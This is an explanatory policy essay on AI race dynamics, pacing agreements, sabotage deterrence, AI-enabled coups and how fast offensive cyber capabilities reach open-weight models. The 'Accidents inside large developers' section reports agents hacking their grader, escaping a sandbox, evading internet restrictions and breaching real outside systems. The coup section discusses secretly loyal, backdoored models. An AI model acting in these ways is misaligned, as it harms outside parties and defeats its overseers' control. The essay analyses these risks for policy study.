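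The outcome depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than an equally safe rival's victory, so it gains *esd*/*μ*. It loses *d* in the one case out of *n* where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*).
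- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*).
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** If the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*, it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake by taking bigger risks.

In each case, teams choose full safety when the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster for illustrative values.

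| Importance of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table, and halving enmity lowers it. The risk is also much lower when skill matters more, because dropping precautions then rarely changes who wins. However, adding a third team slightly reduces the risk if each team knows only its own capability, *μ* is at most 1 and enmity is below one seventh. This is because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions and still win.

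Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that information can increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities have to allow that they might have won safely anyway, while a team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly what it would gain by gambling. But in the rows with an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when everyone knows all the capabilities than when each team knows only its own. When skill matters more, as in the last two rows, public knowledge is the most dangerous case.

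This race is a coordination failure. In the first row, where nobody knows either team's capability, each team would still have an even chance of winning if both took full precautions. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But each team could then do even better by secretly taking slightly fewer precautions than the other.

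In the model, teams race only once and cannot make deals, check on each other or punish cheating. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this in his argument for a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in that practice. If safety helps with hiring, it reduces a team's lead by less. Halving that reduction in the model would double the safety level that teams choose when no team knows its own capability or any other team's, up to the maximum of 1.

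But Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still inadequate. Amodei's evidence is an anecdote about recruitment, which may show that companies copy easy precautions but is weak evidence that they would copy one that made them lose the lead.

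### Threats of sabotage between states

States can punish rivals in ways that the teams in the race model cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's bid for dominance in AI endangers the others. The state might lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and gain a weapon that makes its rivals defenceless, for instance by finding the submarines that carry their nuclear missiles. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means to do so, from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this has little to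 gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already deter each other in this way, and that voluntary pauses by companies cannot end the race between states. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those data centres more transparent.

They would combine this with joint efforts to deny dangerous AI to terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track where advanced chips are, companies would protect their models' weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The large powers can cooperate on this even while they threaten each other. The strategy therefore addresses both large and small actors, but it depends on the capabilities staying scarce, because a state can't sabotage a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

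A serious objection is that rivals may not know when to act. Suppose a rival thinks a project has probability *p* of leading to dominance, which would do the rival harm *D*. Sabotage works with probability *q* and brings retaliation that does the rival harm *C*. The rival gains from sabotage if *pqD* is greater than *C*. If *D* is 100, *q* is one half and *C* is 20, it should attack once *p* passes 40%. But if the state running the project thinks *p* is only 10%, it won't expect an attack and so won't be deterred. Both estimates could be badly wrong, since outsiders can't see unreleased models or software improvements that let a developer do more with the same chips.

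The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, but a state worried about a rival's dominance has to strike before the rival's project succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong, and the strike becomes less likely to work the longer it waits. The target has reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites or put it underground, which would undo the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues want. Damaging a data centre may only delay the project if its staff and model weights survive, and an attack on a nuclear-armed country's territory could start a wider war. Barak imagines one disaster in which China and the United States pursue secret AI projects until one of them thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

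Sabotage is also a poor remedy for domestic abuses, because a government that uses AI to suppress its own population might not threaten any other state enough to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues make a plausible case that rivals would want to stop a conspicuous bid for world dominance, but it is much less plausible that those rivals would recognise the bid in time or that the conflict would end with their attack.

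### Where agreement on pace stood in late 2026

Developers have also been discussing a common pace, which would need no threats of violence. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that they adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and explaining why loss would make a poor limit by itself.

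Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the piece of text that actually comes next, the loss for that piece is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over many pieces. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average, and lower values of both are better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

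Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what a model learns later, during *reinforcement learning*, which uses rewards to train it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

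Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people are worried about, but developers would first have to agree on tests for them.

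Publishing a model's loss also has a disadvantage for the publisher. Pachocki wrote that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The race model suggests that such knowledge can make competitors more reckless. However, Pachocki wants the information to be used to check whether a rival is keeping a promise, which the teams in that model cannot do. OpenAI's figures don't yet allow such a check, because they measure how well its models predict OpenAI's private code.

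Another proposal would limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define that work so that companies can't escape the limit by relabelling it. They exempt some activities, although counting everything a company does would be simplest. They do so partly to let companies use compute for safety, and partly because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

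The companies have agreed on less than these technical discussions might suggest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, noted in July that leading developers had raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown while acknowledging that none of them could bring one about alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed a plan in September with three steps:

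1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei reported in November that evaluators had started work. The second step is harder. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety.

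Later in September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Good audits would help verify a limit on pace, but an agreement to hold audits does not itself impose such a limit.

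In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still presenting three competing proposals to employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. At the end of November, Amodei called for legislation that included a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as confidence in safety grew. They didn't explain how anyone would enforce it, as 凤凰网 noted in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

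Both companies have slowed down voluntarily. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks. These decisions are better evidence than essays that the companies are willing to slow down, but each company chose when to stop and restart, and no rival had to do the same.

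Competition with China limits how much the American companies are willing to slow down. Amodei wrote that slowing down by more than the American lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead, so a six-month lead would allow at most a six-month delay. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued more harshly that any slowdown helps adversaries catch up. According to Berkowitz, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". By early December the companies had individually met part of that challenge but had not agreed on a common measure, a limit or a penalty.

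### Accidents inside large developers

A capability that only its developer can use may still cause harm outside the company. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task, in an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation to support that forecast. The incident occurred at a rival company, though he says similar, less severe ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

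Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In one of OpenAI's other incidents, according to 凤凰网, a training agent got around restrictions on internet access, reached public chatbot services and caused a leak of users' images.

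These accidents involved no malicious user and didn't require published weights. Keeping models inside a few companies reduces the number of places where such accidents can happen, but also means fewer people are watching. Barak argues that closed settings leave more room for unnoticed failures than a product with millions of users does. Government reviews before a model's public release can miss these dangers too. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally.

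Barak finds the way current models fail somewhat reassuring. He believes that they usually misunderstand a task or pursue it in the wrong way, rather than secretly working towards some unrelated goal. If so, one model can monitor another with little risk that the two will conspire. Anthropic's finding of recklessness without concealment fits this description, but the self-sacrifice in the OpenAI incident is harder to reconcile with it. Barak also accepts that the pattern might not last. As AI does more of the work of building its successors, he expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow with each generation. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but nobody has yet shown that they can.

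### Seizing power with AI

People who control advanced AI could also use it to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it possible to seize power without the cooperation of many other people. Coup leaders have always needed others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. If AI systems do the work of these people, a small group may no longer need them.

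The first route they describe is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey that one person, even when the orders are illegal. The systems might be working exactly as ordered, so ordinary tests of whether they follow instructions would not reveal a problem.

Loyalty could also be secret. An executive, or an engineer with enough access, might train a model to appear neutral while serving one person's interests. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and they might eventually run military systems whose operators don't know about the loyalty. Ngo notes that looking for a hidden instruction someone has planted in a model is similar to looking for a model that has deceptive aims of its own. Research on either problem would therefore help with the other.

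A group could also gain power through exclusive access to the most capable AI, even if others had weaker systems. Suppose one company's AI can plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers far better than any AI available outside the company. Its leaders could put large numbers of these systems to work before rivals, courts or the army had anything comparable.

No one has carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the case rests on arguments about what AI could do. The routes differ in how much they depend on a few developers holding the best models. Exclusive access is possible only under that condition. Open loyalty could work even if everyone else had the same AI systems, provided the dictator giving them orders controlled enough of the army. Secret loyalty is easiest to spread where many institutions rely on one supplier.

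Power can become more unequal without a coup. Barak worries about a government that assigns AI to pursue its political opponents, because the systems would not leak, protest or resign as tax officials might. Lawmakers wrote existing laws without anticipating how cheaply AI could identify and watch people. In the United States, legislators and judges have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch, which makes them less able to restrain that branch. People with much more compute could gain a lasting political advantage over everyone else. He is less worried that AI will create a permanent underclass while democracy survives, because voters who suffered would make the government act, than that AI will weaken democracy first.

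### The trade-off between control and distribution

Barak sees many AI policies as choices between control and distribution. Policies that increase control restrict advanced models to governments or trusted organisations, keep research secret and limit open-weight models. They make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous capabilities, but leave those capabilities with the people best placed to seize power. Policies that increase distribution give more people access to strong AI and more information about how companies and governments use it. This makes it harder for any one group to dominate, but may give terrorists the same capabilities.

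A policy can therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well and wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. He is particularly suspicious of measures that reduce competition among developers or reserve the best AI for a few. He works at OpenAI, which sells wide access to its models, so his conclusion suits his employer, though it could still be right.

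A pause on development might give safety research time to catch up, but Barak notes that it could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that had already tested nuclear weapons. Intrusive checks on whether everyone had paused could concentrate power further. If companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete even harder for customers during the pause.

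The trade-off also depends on who the likely attacker is. In Ngo's bioweapons example, someone worried mainly about weapons built by states could favour open release to help defenders, while someone worried about terrorists would oppose it.

Defenders might get most of the benefit without developers publishing model weights, for instance if a developer gave vaccine researchers hosted access. But that depends on whether the developer and its government are willing to help. A country whose likely attacker is the government that controls the hosted models would have good reason to want its own weights.

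Ngo also worried that AI safety would split into two hostile political camps, because he suspected that Democrats worried more about small actors and Republicans more about large ones. He hoped that his idea of misaligned coalitions, which covers both kinds of actor, would keep the two sides together. The idea helps with research on hidden loyalties, but it doesn't help developers decide whether to publish a model's weights, because worry about small actors is a reason to withhold them and worry about large ones is a reason to publish.

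### Limiting the power of large developers

Several proposals would reduce the dangers of concentration without necessarily giving everyone a model's weights. The most direct is to give strong AI to the people who oversee the powerful. Barak argues that courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens all need it. An AI auditor could read more documents than any human staff, which would make it harder to hide wrongdoing in paperwork. Its operators could also delete its memory afterwards, so they might safely let it read secrets they would not show a person.

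Barak doesn't want to rely on AI systems to resist a power grab. A model working inside a secret military network may be unable to tell whether an order is part of a power grab, and he thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to build models that leak secrets whenever they judge it right. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more willing to have models refuse, at least when someone clearly asks for help with a coup. The two positions are compatible if refusal is one safeguard among several, because a model can refuse an obviously illegal order even if nobody expects it to detect its government's secret plans.

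A company that disclosed how it uses AI internally would show outsiders what it can do before it releases anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Publishing these measurements would make it harder for a few executives to build up a secret advantage, and would not require a developer to release any weights.

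But companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Outsiders usually learn less than this, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

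Competition and wider access would reduce dependence on any one developer. If several companies offer equally capable models, no executive has exclusive access to the best one, and a customer who suspects a model of hidden loyalty can use another company's model to check it. Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no single organization can use them unopposed. But in the race model, adding teams usually makes every team less careful. Giving more people access to existing models would not directly have that effect, but the revenue might fund a faster race.

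### Why some consider spread the greater danger

People who worry more about the spread of dangerous capabilities can accept much of this and still oppose publishing weights. A few companies are at least visible, and courts, rivals, shareholders and their own staff can obstruct them. A government that has kept a capability scarce can share it later, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that wide access to AI that can hack or design viruses would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. A single attack may be enough to cause one, whereas someone who wants to rule a country has to overcome many opponents and then stay in power.

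Publishing weights may also leave power unequal, because the number of copies someone can run depends on how many chips they have. If a model needs eight chips per copy, a newspaper with eight chips can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500. If Barak is right that unequal compute leads to unequal political power, publishing the weights leaves much of the problem in place. However, even one copy may be enough for a terrorist who needs advice.

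The argument is weaker where it relies on courts and elections to restrain the powerful, because a successful coup would disable those institutions. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce might be as hard to remove as published weights are to recall. A single copy of a model can also matter a great deal to a newspaper that would otherwise depend on a company or government it is investigating.

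## How do capabilities reach small actors, and how fast?

A small actor can get a dangerous capability by training a model or by using one that someone else has trained. Training gets cheaper every year, but an individual would have to wait several years before they could afford to train a frontier model. Using published weights is much faster. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones (those whose weights the developer keeps private) by three to ten months, depending on who measured and how.

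### Why costs fall and leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats training as two conversions. A developer invests *i* in hardware, which gives it a compute budget *b* = *h*(*i*). Its algorithms then turn that compute into a model with performance *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts text.

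Both conversions improve over time, because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each operation. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

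Suppose the two improvements together multiply what a dollar achieves by *g* every year. After *t* years, a budget of *i* buys the performance that *i* × *g*^*t* would have bought at the start, which Pilz and colleagues call the *performance effect*. A model that cost *c* at the start now costs *c*/*g*^*t*, which they call the *access effect*. Both effects come from the same improvements, so the progress that lets a small company reproduce last year's best model also lets the largest developer build a better one.

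Large developers tend to reach new dangers first, because a new capability usually requires more performance than any earlier model had, and the largest budget buys the most performance. Smaller actors follow as the budget needed for a given level of performance falls. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, an actor with budget *i* will need ln(*I*/*i*)/ln *g* years to reproduce what a budget of *I* can buy today. If *g* is 6, an actor with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 15 months behind.

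The first developer to reach a capability may not notice it before others do. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities can appear abruptly, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some may be discovered only once a model is widely available. Some dangerous capabilities may not require a large budget. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and that similar specialised tools could help with biological weapons. A well-informed small team might develop such a tool before any large developer.

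### What a $100 million model costs later

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how fast the algorithms alone are improving. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score *C* for each model and assumes that *C* = *k* ln *F* + *q*, where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much extra compute raises the score, and *q* is the quality of the algorithms and data.

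The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. For *C* to stay the same, ln *F* has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of *e*^1.77, or about six, every year.

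At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after one year and under $0.5 million after three. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that operations per dollar rise about 1.3-fold a year, and an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year. The table shows the cost of the same model at these rates.

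| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate, algorithms only) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold (algorithms only) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |
| 7.8-fold (6-fold algorithms and 1.3-fold chips) | $13 million | $1.6 million | $210,000 |
| 50-fold (top of the range in Ho and colleagues) | $2 million | $40,000 | $800 |

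The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the LLaMA families imply a four- or fivefold improvement and the third implies 20-fold. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The upper end is hard to believe, because at 50-fold a year, a model equal to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, could be trained for $800 by 2026. Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

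Suppose that the $100 million model has a dangerous capability and that training costs fall sixfold a year. A company with $5 million could train its own version after about 20 months. By then, the large developer's $100 million would buy a model that would have cost $2 billion at the start. An individual with $10,000 would have to wait just over five years to train a version of the original model.

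In practice, large developers also keep raising their budgets. If the leader doubles its spending, it reaches each new capability nearly five months earlier, but the date at which $5 million is enough stays the same. This leaves more time between a danger's first appearance and its spread by this route. Secrecy also lengthens the delay. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders without the latest methods get less from each dollar than the calculation assumes, and they need engineers who can manage a large training run.

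### When leaders run out of room to improve

The leader's advantage shrinks if there is a *performance ceiling*, a level beyond which a better model is hardly any more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a billion dollars on a new one would gain almost nothing. The access effect still continues, so smaller actors catch up.

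A ceiling matters for safety because a large developer might otherwise use its better model for defence. If its model can find software flaws that weaker models miss, maintainers can repair them before most attackers know they exist. Once everyone's model finds nearly every flaw that matters, the large developer can still run more copies at higher speed, but its model will find few, if any, important flaws that attackers' models miss. The outcome then depends more on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

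Even without a ceiling, a lead may help little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker predictor.

### The cost of using a model

Many small actors will never train a model, so the cost of using an existing one matters more to them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes work at the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

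The sixfold figure is the fall in training compute, while the 13-fold figure refers to the price a customer pays for answers of a given quality. Paying that price does not let the customer own a model or train one. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake, because they measure different things and share some causes. Better algorithms, for example, can make a model cheaper both to train and to run.

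Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year, slowing to about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out under their article that AI companies also sell at a loss, in which case part of the fall reflects investors' money rather than better technology. A subsidised price is just as useful to an attacker while the subsidy lasts. Multi-step attacks also need retries and supporting software, so their cost may fall more slowly than the price of answering exam questions.

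Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle as well. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Anyone with such a card can run these models without a cloud company's permission, though those measures don't show whether models of that size can do serious damage.

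### Routes that skip training

The calculation above assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in their paper, because there are much faster ways to get a capability.

As soon as a developer starts selling access to a hosted model, a customer with a credit card can use the same model as a large company, subject to the developer's safeguards. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model to gain more influence over its behaviour.

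Theft could be even faster, since a thief could take a model before its developer released it. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. But getting to the weights is hard, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. A low-resource actor would be more likely to receive stolen weights from one of these thieves than to steal them itself.

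Distillation spares a developer much of the work of discovering how to produce good outputs, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the poor results of Moonshot's model Kimi K3 on computer attacks support the accusation. This argument would make sense if Anthropic's models had refused to demonstrate those skills, because a copier can learn only from the outputs it gets. But a developer with less compute or less specialist data might get the same results without copying anything, so they are weak evidence of distillation.

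The last route is to download published weights. A company must first train a strong model to publish, and some have done this surprisingly quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's general index and GPT-5 scored 150. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, matching GPT-5 with an eleventh of its compute should take about 16 months, but Moonshot came close in less than six months. Distillation could explain some of the difference, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate or faster progress in algorithms.

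How fast capabilities reach most small actors depends on a few well-funded companies that can train a model near the frontier and choose to publish it. This makes the coordination problem smaller in one respect, because an agreement to withhold a particular capability would need the consent of companies such as Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, but not of everyone who might download their models. The agreement would still have the weakest-link problem.

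### Measuring the lag in computer attacks

The best evidence on a dangerous capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for more than ten years of such experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million *tokens* (pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model from five months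 earlier.

The other test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and stalled around step 11. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then.

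From these results AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. An attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and they asked again.

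AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated slightly what a determined user could get from them. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The results also cover only computer attacks, and AISI warns against applying them to anything else, so a four-month lag in hacking is not evidence of a similar lag in biology.

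### Kimi K3 and its successor

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. According to CAISI (2026), the model reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

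The gap was wider when the models had to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. The benchmark used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, letting an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would have had more trouble getting these results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

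*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's test of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 could solve some by the summer. The strongest closed models still had a clear lead, which Irregular attributes less to knowledge of computer security than to their ability to stay organised through a long operation and recover from setbacks.

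Moonshot's next model soon closed that gap. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. Anyone could therefore download a model with similar skill at these tests about five months after Mythos 5's release.

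*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on one small network in three out of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 just missed. With so few attempts, either model could be considerably more reliable than the other. The results do show that an open-weight model can now carry out a whole attack of this kind, for about $42 per success. The networks again had no human defenders, and AISI cautions that the results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended one.

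Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network attack, but two newer OpenAI models already had. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, that would happen between April and July.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Estimates of the lag vary by a factor of about three. The table includes those by Raschka and Barry mentioned earlier.

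| Measurement | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | about 3 months | general index |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | general index |
| 9 public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months | various skills |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | computer attacks |
| Barry | 6–7 months | computer attack and defence |
| 8 private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | various skills |

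The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a single comparison of 17 tests. For each test, the comparison measured the time between a closed model first passing a certain score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model first passing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for those scores.

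Open models lag further on private tests, most likely because the questions in public tests are on the internet. Developers can train on those questions by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. The comparison suggests that open-weight developers do more of this. If so, an index that relies heavily on public benchmarks would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

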